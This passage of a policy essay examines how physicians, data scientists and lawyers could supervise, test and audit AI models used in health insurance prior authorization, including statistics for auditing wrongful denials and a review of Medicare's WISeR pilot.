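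A good reason to include patients on the panel is that physicians have no special authority on how much risk is worth accepting to save a given amount of money. That judgment partly determines whether it is acceptable to send the hip patient home with, say, a one-in-ten chance of a fall.

The article contains no experiment, so its claim that such a system would probably be more accurate and consistent than current review is a forecast. Its training plan also reintroduces the old labels. Lenert and colleagues suggest first building a base model from the millions of authorization decisions made each year, then adjusting it with smaller sets of panel judgments. They note that developers can adapt language models to a new task with 100 examples or fewer. But 100 panel judgments probably could not undo what a model had learned from millions of past decisions, at least for kinds of request the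 panel never saw. Vendors could also train on the public test's published cases, so the certifier would have to keep some cases secret.

Researchers have since tested language models on several parts of the authorization process. Two of the tests, both from 2026, graded the models against written rules. This is cheaper than convening a panel, but it cannot show whether the rules are fair.

### Criteria, missing facts and thresholds

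Even a panel's label is right only under the criteria it applied. If an insurer relaxes its rule on rehabilitation stays in January, last year's correct denials become bad training examples. Mello and colleagues note that training data may lag behind changes in coverage policy. A physician could require the developer to record which version of the criteria each label is based on, and could decide which old cases are still valid examples. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates voted in 2026 to seek laws requiring insurers to disclose the clinical logic, evidence sources and version history of any AI tool used in a denial.

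Files often lack the fact on which a coverage criterion depends, and better writing software for doctors may not solve this. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three language models on writing requests, withholding the insurers' denial criteria because a doctor's software would not normally have them. The letters had strong clinical content but weaker administrative detail. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) graded ChatGPT-5's letters in 29 kidney-care scenarios on correctness and clinical reasoning. A letter can do well on both measures and still omit the fact that the insurer's criterion requires.

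Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested AI models on the insurer's task. They had six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI apply South Korea's national coverage rules to 222 invented cases involving drugs for gynaecological cancers. In a third of the cases, the file lacked information the rule required, so the correct answer was that eligibility could not yet be determined. For example, one drug required the patient to be on her second line of treatment, but the file did not give the line.

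The six models' overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. On the cases with missing facts it was only 44.6% to 70.3%, and nearly all the wrong answers there were "eligible". Of the 235 errors, 196 came from filling in missing facts instead of withholding judgment. Instructing the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

If the software is only allowed to approve requests, this tendency costs the insurer money but doesn't deny anyone care. In a tool that also recommends denials, a missing fact could do more harm, for instance if the model treated the hip patient's home as having a lift. For each criterion, a physician could decide whether a missing fact should lead to a phone call, a human reviewer or an approval. She might require someone to ask where the patient lives before any request for rehabilitation days can go forward for denial.

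The threshold for sending a case to a human also involves a medical judgment, because it depends on the harm done by delaying care and by approving unneeded care, both of which an accountant working alone might put at zero. Automatic approval is cheaper when (1 − p) × w < r, where p is the estimated probability that the request meets the standard, w is the cost of an unwarranted approval and r is the cost of a review that would have prevented it. This puts the approval threshold, t, at 1 − r/w. With a $50 review and a $1,000 service, t is 0.95. If a physician judges that waiting for a review harms the average patient by the equivalent of $150, r rises to $200 and t falls to 0.80. If the service is dangerous for people who don't need it, w and t both rise.

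The formula is reliable only if p is accurate. A model that copied the insurer's decisions in the worked example would give low probabilities to the 40 requests that deserved approval. Those requests would have to wait for a reviewer, who might see the low score and start out doubting them.

A language model may not supply a usable probability. Running each case several times and looking for disagreement may be a poor substitute. When Seo and colleagues ran every case three times, only one of 1,332 combinations of case and model produced three different answers, though two-to-one splits may have been more useful.

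### The test before release

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) reports that 60% of studies of medical language models test them with questions from doctors' exams, and argues that hospitals should check whether a test's scores support the claims based on them. Insurers should do the same, because a model can pass a licensing exam and still misapply a rule to an incomplete file.

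*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends checking whether an evaluation study has an appropriate reference standard and enough cases. For coverage models, the number of denials matters more than the number of requests. A random sample of 100 requests from the worked example would contain about ten denials. If four of those were wrong, the true share of wrong denials could plausibly be from 17% to 69% (a 95% confidence interval). If 40 out of 100 denials were wrong, the range would be 31% to 50%. Physicians should therefore fill the test set with likely denials and the unusual patients they worry about.

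The test should also resemble the work the model will do. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the company Actava AI, tested language models in simulated clinic and insurer software. In the insurer's role, a model had to take in a request, check the policy, pass the case through nurse and physician review and issue a determination. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of these tasks. A model failed a task if it got any required element wrong, so the scores may understate how often it reached the right decision. GPT-5.5 completed 32.0% when it handled the cases one at a time, but only 2.7% when it had to work through all 25 in a single session. An insurer that tested it only on single cases would have learned little about how it performs on many cases in a row.

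### Buying a general language model

So far, "training" has meant building a model for coverage decisions. An insurer may instead buy a general language model that its developer has already trained on vast amounts of text. The insurer's physicians cannot supervise that training and may never find out what it included, but they can still govern the instructions, the policies that the system retrieves, the patient details it receives, the test cases and the thresholds.

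The documents a model is given can greatly affect its performance. Chen and colleagues gave their models a handbook of 1,290 documents. When they removed the part that explains how to do the work, GPT-5.5's score on the insurer's tasks fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Removing the library of medical policies and drug criteria hardly changed the score. This is surprising if one expects performance to depend mainly on the clinical rules, and it is a reason to test whether a model uses the policies it retrieves. Clerical choices can matter too. Seo and colleagues found that the models they tested did worse when they received the coverage rules as extracted text instead of the original PDF, a change that a technician might make without telling any physician.

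However, instructing a model to be unbiased does not always prevent bias. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, act as an insurer's medical reviewer in 19,900 runs. They instructed it to be unbiased and had it choose between two ways of rebuilding a patient's tongue after cancer surgery: a simple skin graft or a costlier flap of tissue from the forearm. It chose the flap for 60% of 30-year-old White men and 30% of 30-year-old Black men with the same cancer, and its explanations did not mention race.

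The direction of the bias varied. When the prompt described 30-year-old patients by race and socioeconomic status, the model chose the flap for 57% of well-off Black patients and 24% of well-off White ones. The study is better evidence that irrelevant details affected the model's choices than that the model always favoured one group.

Adding details of the tumour raised the figure to 98–100% for every combination of race with age and sex, or with socioeconomic status, but to only 60% among patients who used illicit drugs. The added text also said that the flap was likely to give better function, which almost supplied the answer. Even so, physicians who controlled the inputs could require the clinical facts that should decide a request, remove details that shouldn't, such as race and postcode, and check whether changing an irrelevant detail changes the result.

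A tool's training can also resume after an insurer buys it. Mello and colleagues note that some tools learn from which outputs their users accept. Each time a hurried reviewer accepts a wrong denial from such a tool, she adds a wrong label to its training data. Physicians should decide whether a tool may learn this way, and should have the insurer keep using the version they tested until a new one passes their tests.

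### Disagreement, secrecy and changing criteria

Physicians disagree with one another, so a panel's label may be unreliable. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a study of chatbots' advice on preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes, five experts independently judged 20 cases. They all agreed on every patient's risk category, but they were unanimous on the type of referral in only 11 cases and split three to two in five others. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, doctors who reviewed assessments of people's ability to work reached a reliability of 0.39, where 0.7 counts as good. By contrast, the experts and the utilization review nurse in Seo and colleagues' study initially agreed on 95% of cases, because they were applying explicit rules.

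Disagreement therefore seems to be worst on the requests that need the most judgment, which are the ones that usually reach an insurer's physician. Using the insurer's past decisions does not avoid the problem, because reviewers who might have disagreed with each other made those decisions too. Each file has only one decision, so nobody can see where a colleague would have decided differently.

The experts in the foot ulcer study settled their differences before testing the chatbots. This simplifies scoring but discards useful information about where they disagreed. A model that sided with the minority in all five split cases would score 75%, as though it had made five plain mistakes. A panel for a coverage model could record its votes and have requests like the split cases sent to a human. It also matters who appoints the panel, because an insurer could fill it with physicians known to be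 strict.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they had the software's inputs, predictions and target, as well as the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get all this information. Wu and colleagues could only send queries, so they could show that irrelevant details changed the answers, but not why. Similarly, a physician who tests a secret model with her own cases can find out that it underestimates stays for people who live alone, but not that it was trained on the number of days insurers paid for.

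An insurer can still refuse to buy a vendor's model. Mello and colleagues want healthcare providers to make vendors disclose performance data and known limitations, and insurers could demand the same, plus the source of the reference labels. A vendor can describe its labels without handing over its code. If the vendor refuses, the supervising physician should be able to veto the purchase or limit the tool to approvals. Disclosure to the insurer does less for doctors and patients outside the company. According to Mello and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI.

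The remaining objection is that a sound model starts making errors when the criteria change. Suppose the insurer drops a requirement on which 25 of the 60 correct denials in the worked example depended. The model that copies past decisions still scores 100% against the old labels, but 65 of its 100 denials are now wrong.

A language model that reads the current policy should stay accurate for longer, though a policy update can still cause errors. In Seo and colleagues' test, the models recognised missing information in an average of only 16.7% of the relevant uterine cancer cases, and the drugs for that cancer included those with the most complicated rules. If an insurer adds conditions to a policy, performance may fall even when the system retrieves the right document.

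Output monitoring is meant to detect such a decline once the model is in use. Design supervisors can decide in advance which changes require a new test and keep the model out of use until it passes. The AMA's 2026 policy calls for a new audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change materially, and at least once a year.

The main difficulty may be the number of tools. Mello and colleagues mention a large insurer with 1,000 of them, and consider meaningful oversight unrealistic when insurers adopt so many so quickly. If five panellists each spent ten minutes on every test case, with 100 cases per tool, reviewing all 1,000 tools once a year would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 46 people working full time. Most of those tools are presumably unrelated to medical necessity, so the actual figure would be much lower. An insurer that still found the reviews too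 expensive could use fewer tools.

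## Monitoring what a model puts out

A test before release covers only the requests the testers thought to include. Once an insurer is using the model, hospitals change their forms, doctors ask for new treatments and reviewers get used to the software. Output monitoring can detect the effects of these changes because it compares results across many patients and over time.

Suppose an insurer's criteria for a back operation require six weeks of physical therapy first. In May, a hospital moves its therapy notes to a page of the electronic record that the insurer's software does not read. The insurer used to deny 10 of the hospital's 100 monthly requests for the operation, and now it denies 30. A physician who opens one of these files sees a rule that requires therapy and a summary that lists none, so the denial looks sound. But plotting the denials by hospital and week would show that they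 tripled when the record changed.

The same kind of comparison can show that an insurer denies rehabilitation more often to people whose notes are in Spanish. A difference does not prove that any denial was wrong, because the groups may ask for different care, so the analyst has to compare similar requests.

Denial rates are easy to monitor because the insurer already has the data. An insurer that handles 2,000 requests a week and denies 10% of them should expect about 200 denials. With only chance variation, the number would fall between about 174 and 226 in 19 weeks out of 20, so somebody should look into a week with 250. But the rate can stay steady while the model makes more mistakes. If a new version started denying 50 sound requests a week and approving 50 unsound ones, the weekly total would still be 200.

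### Four measures

To notice that kind of change, an insurer has to know which decisions were wrong. Two of the measures below require physicians to judge a set of requests again. The insurer can calculate the other two from its own logs, which may be why they are more common on dashboards.

| Measure | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial rate | Wrongful denials ÷ all denials | Independent judgment of denied requests |
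| Wrongful approval rate | Approved requests that did not meet the standard ÷ all approvals | Independent judgment of approved requests |
| Reviewer disagreement rate | Model recommendations that reviewers rejected ÷ recommendations they reviewed | The insurer's logs |
| Delay | Time of the answer − time of the request, as a median and as the share past the deadline | The insurer's logs |

The disagreement rate is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers reject 2% of the model's recommended denials, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. Comparing reviewers is more informative. If the insurer assigns requests at random and one physician rejects 12% of recommendations over several hundred cases while her colleague rejects 1%, at least one of them is probably making a lot of mistakes.

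The average response time for completed requests can understate delay because it excludes requests still waiting. A company that answers easy requests within an hour and leaves hard ones in the queue can report a very short average. The reported share of late requests should therefore cover every request whose deadline has passed, answered or not.

### What appeals leave out

The overturn rate is a tempting substitute for the wrongful denial rate because the appeals process already produces it. If an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 1,000, and the insurer overturns 800, the overturn rate is 80%.

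Of the 10,000 denials, 1,000 were appealed and 800 of those were overturned. If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, then between 800 (8%) and 9,800 (98%) of all the denials were wrong. The lower figure applies if all 9,000 unappealed denials were right, and the higher figure if they were all wrong. The appeals cannot narrow this range, because nobody examined those 9,000. In general, with D denials, A appeals and R reversals, the share of wrong denials lies between R/D and (R + D − A)/D.

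Bair points out that a low appeal rate may reflect the burden of appealing, or patients who settled for a different treatment, so it doesn't show that the unappealed denials were mostly sound. Patrick and Adamala (2025), in *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions*, a policy memo to Congress, note that an appeal can take 15 to 30 days or longer, while rehabilitation stays usually last from days to several weeks. The hip patient, who wanted ten more days in her nursing facility, could be home before she got an answer.

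The overturn rate can also move in the wrong direction. If the insurer makes its appeal form longer and the 500 people with the weakest cases give up, it might overturn the denials in 450 of the remaining 500 appeals. Its overturn rate then rises to 90%, although its denials are as good as before. If it instead becomes stricter about appeals and overturns only 400 of the original 1,000 denials, the rate falls to 40% and the insurer looks twice as accurate.

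### Auditing a random sample

A better audit starts with a list of every denial in the period, including partial ones, such as approving four days of care when the doctor asked for ten. Someone outside the department that issued the denials draws 400 at random, so the sample includes unappealed denials roughly in proportion to their share of the total.

The organisers next remove the model's score and recommendation, any software-written summary, and the first reviewer's decision and reasons. They should also mix in approved requests, because auditors who know that every file ended in a denial can still infer the insurer's answer.

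Two physicians with experience of the condition then judge each file independently, using the original notes and the criteria in force on the day of the decision. Each should record whether the file justified a denial and whether the patient actually needed the care. These answers can differ, because a file that omits the hip patient's stairs may justify a denial that is still wrongful. Calling the facility to check takes time, so the auditors might do it for a random subset of files.

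When the two physicians disagree, a third resolves the disagreement without knowing the insurer's decision. The audit report should state how often the first two disagreed. A wrongful denial rate of 15% is much less convincing if they initially disagreed about 30% of the files than if they disagreed about 3%.

Suppose they conclude that 60 of the 400 denials were wrong. The estimated error rate, p, is 60/400, or 15%. With n = 400 files, its margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 percentage points. The insurer can be fairly confident that between 11.5% and 18.5% of its 10,000 denials were wrong, which is 1,150 to 1,850 denials. This range is much narrower than the 8% to 98% estimated from the appeals.

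If two physicians each spent ten minutes on every one of the 400 denials, they would need about 133 hours in total. Even with the calls, the disputed files and a batch of approvals, the audit would probably take two or three months of one doctor's time. The inspector general's older review of Medicare Advantage denials also used a sample rather than appeals, so the method is practical.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which files are sampled. Suppose 10% of denials are wrong, and the auditors miss a tenth of those and mistakenly flag 5% of the correct denials. They would then report an error rate of about 13.5%, and auditing more files would only make them more confident in the wrong number. An insurer can estimate this kind of error by giving auditors some files a second time, without telling them, and checking whether they reach the same conclusion, although that won't reveal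 mistakes they make consistently.

### Small groups of patients

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 denials involve patients who live alone. A random sample of 400 would include about 20 of them. If six of those 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate for the group would be 30%, twice the overall rate, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 52%. The audit could not establish that denials are wrong more often for these patients than for others.

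Auditors would need about 220 of this group's 500 files to get a margin of 3.5 points at an error rate near 15%. That is 44% of the group's denials, while the same precision overall requires only 4% of all denials. The practical solution is to draw a separate, larger sample from the group and correct for it when calculating the overall rate. Say auditors find 60 errors in 200 files from people who live alone, and 56 in 400 files from everyone else. Pooling the files gives an overall error rate of 19.3%, but weighting each group by its share of all denials corrects this to 14.8%.

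Auditors who check many groups will also get false alarms. If 40 groups are treated identically and each gets a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two will look different by chance. A second sample from the flagged groups would usually show whether the difference is real, but if it is, patients would wait longer for a correction.

### Why approvals need checking

Nobody appeals an approval, so wrong approvals can go unnoticed for years. They cost money, and an unnecessary operation can injure the patient.

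An insurer can also improve its wrongful denial rate by approving everything. Something close to this happened in Medicare's WISeR pilot. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, one of the contracted companies, told CMS that its software was not fully working and that it would automatically approve all requests until the software was ready, according to records the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. That was probably better for patients than using untested software to deny care. But a regulator who counted only wrongful denials would have found none, and might have concluded that the software worked well.

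Wrong approvals are likely to be a small share of a large number of approvals. If the insurer in the audit approved 90,000 requests, and auditors found eight wrong approvals in a sample of 400, the rate would be 2%, with a range of about 1% to 4%, or roughly 900 to 3,500 requests. Approvals can also reveal unequal treatment. If the model wrongly approves 6% of requests from one group and 1% from another, it is more lenient with the first group, even if both groups have the same wrongful denial rate.

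### When to suspend a model

An insurer should decide before the audit what result would make it stop using the model, because afterwards it will be easy to find a reason to wait another quarter. If the limit is a wrongful denial rate of 10%, the audit result of 15% is clearly over it, since even the bottom of the range is 11.5%.

It is safer to let a model recommend denials only while the whole range lies below the limit than to suspend it only when the whole range lies above. With a limit of 10% and an audit of 400 files, the model could stay in use if auditors found no more than about 28 wrong denials. An insurer that wanted to pass with a higher share of wrong denials would have to audit more files. The other rule would reward insurers for auditing as little as possible. If auditors read only 50 files and found eight wrong denials, the estimate would be 16%, but the model would stay in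 use because such a small audit gives a wide range, about 8% to 29%, which extends below the limit.

The best objection to a fixed limit is that physicians working without the model may do worse. If 13% of their denials are wrong, an audit result of 15% plus or minus 3.5 points for denials made with the model doesn't show that the model did any harm, and suspending it might not help anyone. An insurer could test this by having physicians review a random sample of requests without the model. This comparison is expensive, because auditors would need about 2,300 denials from each group to measure the difference between two rates near 15% to within two points. A fixed limit is much cheaper to enforce, and an insurer that thinks its limit is too strict can pay for the comparison.

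An insurer should suspend at least part of its software's work, without waiting to calculate an error rate, if the software has sent out denials that no clinician reviewed or is misreading the records of a whole hospital. The insurer could stop showing reviewers the recommended denials for the affected service and let the software keep approving clear cases, as long as those approvals are sound. It would need enough reviewers for the extra work, or patients would wait longer while it fixed the error.

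### What the law requires

Few laws come close to requiring this. An insurer could probably satisfy California's loosely worded duty of periodic review by looking at its overturn rate every few years. The Texas commissioner can inspect a company's system at any time, but if the commissioner never does, the company may never have to count its errors.

Alabama requires insurers that use AI in prior authorization to base their decisions on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, according to KFF. Because this rule covers individual decisions, an insurer could follow it, and even certify its compliance every year, without measuring how often it wrongly denied care. Washington's ban on discrimination by these tools may do more for monitoring than it appears to, because an insurer can hardly know whether it is complying unless it compares results between groups.

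In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin as a template for state regulators, and by early April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin covers all state-regulated insurance, including car and home insurance, at every stage from pricing to claims. Regulators may ask about the outcomes of any system an insurer uses, and for information on validation, testing and continuing audits. This includes systems used by vendors, which matters when a vendor reviews the coverage requests. But this general guidance does not define a wrongful denial, and KFF's account of it mentions no role for physicians.

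It is unclear whether the AMA's 2026 call for regular audits applies to insurers. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* describes the audits as part of a policy on clinical decision support, which is software that advises doctors treating patients. But the tools to be audited are "AI-driven clinical review tools", and "clinical review" is also a common name for what insurers' nurses and physicians do. In a separate policy on coverage decisions, the AMA asks for physician review, current medical evidence and transparency. The AMA could remove the doubt by adding the audits to that policy.

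| Rule or proposal | Monitoring | Physician's part in monitoring | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Insurer reviews its tools periodically | None required | Written policies on request, but no results |
| Texas SB 815 | Commissioner may inspect at any time | None required | None specified |
| Alabama | Insurer ensures that decisions reflect the individual patient | None specified | None specified |
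| NAIC model bulletin | Insurer keeps controls; regulator may ask for outcomes and audits | None specified | None specified |
| AMA audit policy, 2026 | Audits annually and after significant changes, possibly not of insurers' tools | Not specified | Not specified |

Utah comes closer to requiring publication than the states in the table. Companies there must tell the public, the state insurance department, doctors in their networks and patients that they use AI in utilization review. A patient can learn from this that a model may have been involved in her denial, but not how often the model is wrong. Federal rules make many insurers publish denial and overturn rates, so the public gets the figure with the 8% to 98% problem. Patrick and Adamala want Congress to go further by amending ERISA to require auditable logs and independent validation that includes disparities between groups. Their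 proposal would cover workers in self-insured plans, whom state laws mostly do not reach.

### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) is the most revealing example so far of a public agency monitoring such systems. CMS is running it from January 2026 until the end of 2031 in six states, each with its own contractor: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington.

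CMS began with 13 services that it considered prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes for wounds. It had some reason for concern, since the average payment for a skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Emergency care is exempt. Doctors who don't ask for approval in advance can still provide the service, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

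CMS does not let the software refuse a request on its own. An "appropriately licensed" clinician, not necessarily a physician, must review every refusal, which CMS calls a non-affirmation. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that these safeguards are enough, because busy clinicians often defer to software.

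### How the companies are paid

CMS calculates the savings that the companies share in by multiplying the number of refused requests that never led to a payment by the average past payment for that service in the region. EFF puts the companies' share at up to 20%, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25%. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

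A company earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets it approved within 120 days, according to the National Law Review. It also loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal. These safeguards are sensible, but they work only if somebody challenges the refusal. Otherwise, the company earns the same from a wrong refusal as from a correct one.

CMS's audits and quality scores are supposed to deal with those cases. CMS says it regularly audits whether the companies' decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria. It also scores them on refusals and successful appeals, on how quickly and clearly they answer, and on signs that patients needed other services or urgent care afterwards. But according to the contract records EFF obtained, a low score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%.

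Suppose a company keeps 20% of the savings and refuses 1,000 requests that never lead to a payment, each for a service that used to cost $1,000. It earns $200,000, or $180,000 after the largest quality deduction. If 150 of those refusals were wrong, a more careful company that approved those requests would avoid the deduction but earn only $170,000, before paying for the extra care. On these figures, careless review is more profitable whenever wrong refusals that nobody challenges exceed 10% of the total. CMS has other sanctions, including withholding payments entirely, so the calculation shows only that the quality score is too weak to make careful review more profitable by itself.

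### What the first results show

The best-documented problem is delay. The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days, according to EFF. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. On February 6, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter had not sent any prior authorization decision letters when CMS wrote to it on February 27, so an average based on letters sent would not have included its delays.

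Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. The survey was small and the hospitals have a stake in the outcome, but their reports are consistent with CMS's letters. The letters are also evidence that monitoring can work. CMS noticed the backlogs within weeks, demanded explanations and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay when its online portal was late.

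There is much less evidence on wrong refusals. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS told Virtix in March that its "denial patterns" raised questions. A high refusal rate does not prove error here, because CMS chose these services suspecting that doctors overuse them. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after review. If both figures describe the same requests, 22 of every 38 that failed at first were later approved. Some of the 22 were presumably missing a document, and nobody has reported how many of the remaining 16 deserved approval.

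In a research letter in JAMA, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured how much care the prior authorization pilot prevented. To account for national trends, they compared the change in use of the targeted services in the six pilot states with the change in the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget reports that use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, which makes the pilot the likely cause of the declines.

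Neprash said that they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". CMS could answer part of that question with a random, blinded audit of refusals. No error rate from its existing audits appears to be public. Such an audit would still miss patients whose doctors stopped asking for approval. Bair warns that slow payment after a service could lead practices to ask for deposits or stop offering it, which would reduce access without any denials. To find these patients, CMS would have to follow people with the same condition inside and outside the pilot states and compare how they fared.

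### What Bair wants the pilot to demonstrate

Bair thinks savings alone would not justify WISeR. He wants CMS to show that patients do well on outcomes they care about, that doctors can effectively contest a refusal, and that the pilot does not widen existing disparities.

He proposes that each company disclose whether its AI extracts documents, sorts requests or recommends decisions. Every refusal should cite the exact coverage criterion, list the missing evidence with acceptable examples, address possible exceptions for the patient and include a clinician's attestation. CMS should also measure pain, mobility, quality of life and how long doctors wait to be paid, and break the results down by patient group.

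Judging by the public record, WISeR is far from meeting this standard. CMS complained to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters, and doctors can't contest reasons they haven't been given. Structured reasons would also make audits cheaper, because an analyst could count how often each criterion led to a refusal and send suspicious cases to physicians. Auditors would still need a random sample, because a company can give a precise reason that is wrong.

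EFF reports that a CMS planning document from June 2025 considers adding more urgent services to WISeR in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Delays could be dangerous for these patients, not only painful as they are for someone waiting for a back injection. ExecutiveGov's *Brandt* reports that Kimberly Brandt, CMS's deputy administrator, acknowledged in October that "there are a lot of things about WISeR that are not working". She said the lessons included continuous oversight of the technology, human clinical review and attention to doctors' feedback.

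### The effort in Congress to end it

Opponents first challenged how CMS had launched the pilot. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. That allowed senators to seek a vote on repealing it. Senator Ron Wyden proposed a repeal resolution, but Republicans refused in July to take it up, winning the vote by 50 to 46 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

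House Republicans had been less protective of the pilot. In June, the Republican-controlled Appropriations Committee approved a ban on spending federal money on WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, called the vote another sign of lawmakers' concern. The spending bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary one that left the pilot running.

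That temporary funding expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. Opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending bill, but Holland & Knight (2026) expected another short extension into early 2027. It also expected the health spending bill to be among the last to appear, if it appears at all. The pilot will therefore probably enter its second year before Congress votes on its funding again.

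## Dividing the work between physicians, technologists and outside reviewers

The AMA would give physicians the leading role in choosing a coverage model's labels, setting its thresholds, comparing its error rates and deciding when to switch it off. But much of this work requires knowledge that physicians rarely have, and some requires knowledge that neither physicians nor programmers have.

### Three faults in one model

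Physicians can judge whether care is necessary, recognise when a patient is an exception to the rule, and estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Data scientists can tell whether the training cases resemble the patients the model will be used for (sampling) and whether the data include clues to the answer that won't be available when the model is used (leakage). They can also check whether 80% of the requests that score 0.8 meet the standard (calibration), and whether accuracy has fallen since launch (drift). Coverage lawyers know what the insurer has promised to pay for.

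Suppose the hip patient's insurer uses a model that treats falling pain scores as a sign of recovery. A geriatrician would object, because some patients become confused after hip surgery and stop reporting pain, and these patients need more care. A data scientist might find nothing wrong, because low pain scores came before discharge in the old records and the model therefore predicts discharge well.

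The same model checks for a therapy schedule covering the days the facility has requested. Nearly every approved request in the training data had one, but only because the facility writes the schedule after the insurer approves the stay. New requests never include it, so the model scores them too low. A physician who opened an old file would see an ordinary, relevant document, while a data scientist would compare the dates and find that the schedule was written after the decision.

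The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a data fault that Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, uses as an example. A program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease.

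Finally, the insurer's criteria require measurable improvement every week. Many physicians would accept that rule for rehabilitation, and tests would show that the model applies it correctly. But if the policy promises skilled care that a patient needs either to improve or to keep the abilities she has, a lawyer would see that the rule is stricter than the contract. The government settled a similar dispute over Medicare in 2013, in *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, by agreeing to clarify that coverage of skilled care does not depend on whether the patient can improve.

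Each of these experts could check the model competently and still miss two of its three faults. They also need to check each other's fixes. For example, if the geriatrician replaces the pain score with a therapist's mobility assessment, the data scientist may find that small facilities rarely record one.

### Who decides, and who can say no

In hospitals, often no one is responsible for monitoring AI. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. One computer scientist did not think machine learning researchers should have to make sure a tool worked well in use. Another said IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". A legal expert compared relying on the physician to sending every player off a soccer field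 except the goalkeeper.

One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues also suggest that institutions have a reason not to look for such errors, because they may escape liability for harms they never knew about. The sample was small and did not cover insurers, but an insurer that never measures its wrongful denials may escape liability in the same way.

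No law or proposal described so far assigns all of these tasks. The table is a synthesis that assigns them according to what each profession can detect, and adjusts for what each has to gain.

| Task | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reference label | Data scientists and patients | Physicians who treat the condition | Coverage lawyer, if the label is stricter than the contract |
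| Setting the approval threshold | Data scientists and finance staff | Medical director | Data scientist, if the scores are poorly calibrated |
| Testing before use | Physicians, who pick the hard cases | Data scientists who did not build the model | Medical director, and an outside reviewer if the model will recommend denials |
| Investigating a cluster of denials | Nurses and coverage lawyers | A physician and a data scientist together | Nobody |
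| Suspending a model | Anyone who finds a problem | Medical director | Nobody |

The veto is limited because it gives a lawyer who works for the insurer power over a medical label. She can block a label that is stricter than the policy but not one that is more generous. If the insurer thinks a label is too generous, it can rewrite its criteria, which regulators can read.

The approval threshold affects both spending and how many patients wait for a reviewer. Business managers would probably claim it as a spending decision, but a physician is better placed to judge what the wait does to patients. The data scientist needs a veto because a score may not match the share of requests that meet the standard. Suppose the physician sets the threshold at 0.95, expecting 5% of the requests with that score to be unwarranted. If only 80% of them meet the standard, she will approve four times as many unwarranted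 requests at that score as she intended.

Data scientists decide whether a model has passed its test, because the physicians chose the label and would be judging their own work. The physicians also may not know whether 100 cases are enough. Physicians' organisations might still object to this arrangement. The medical director keeps a veto for a model that does well on average but makes a kind of mistake she considers intolerable.

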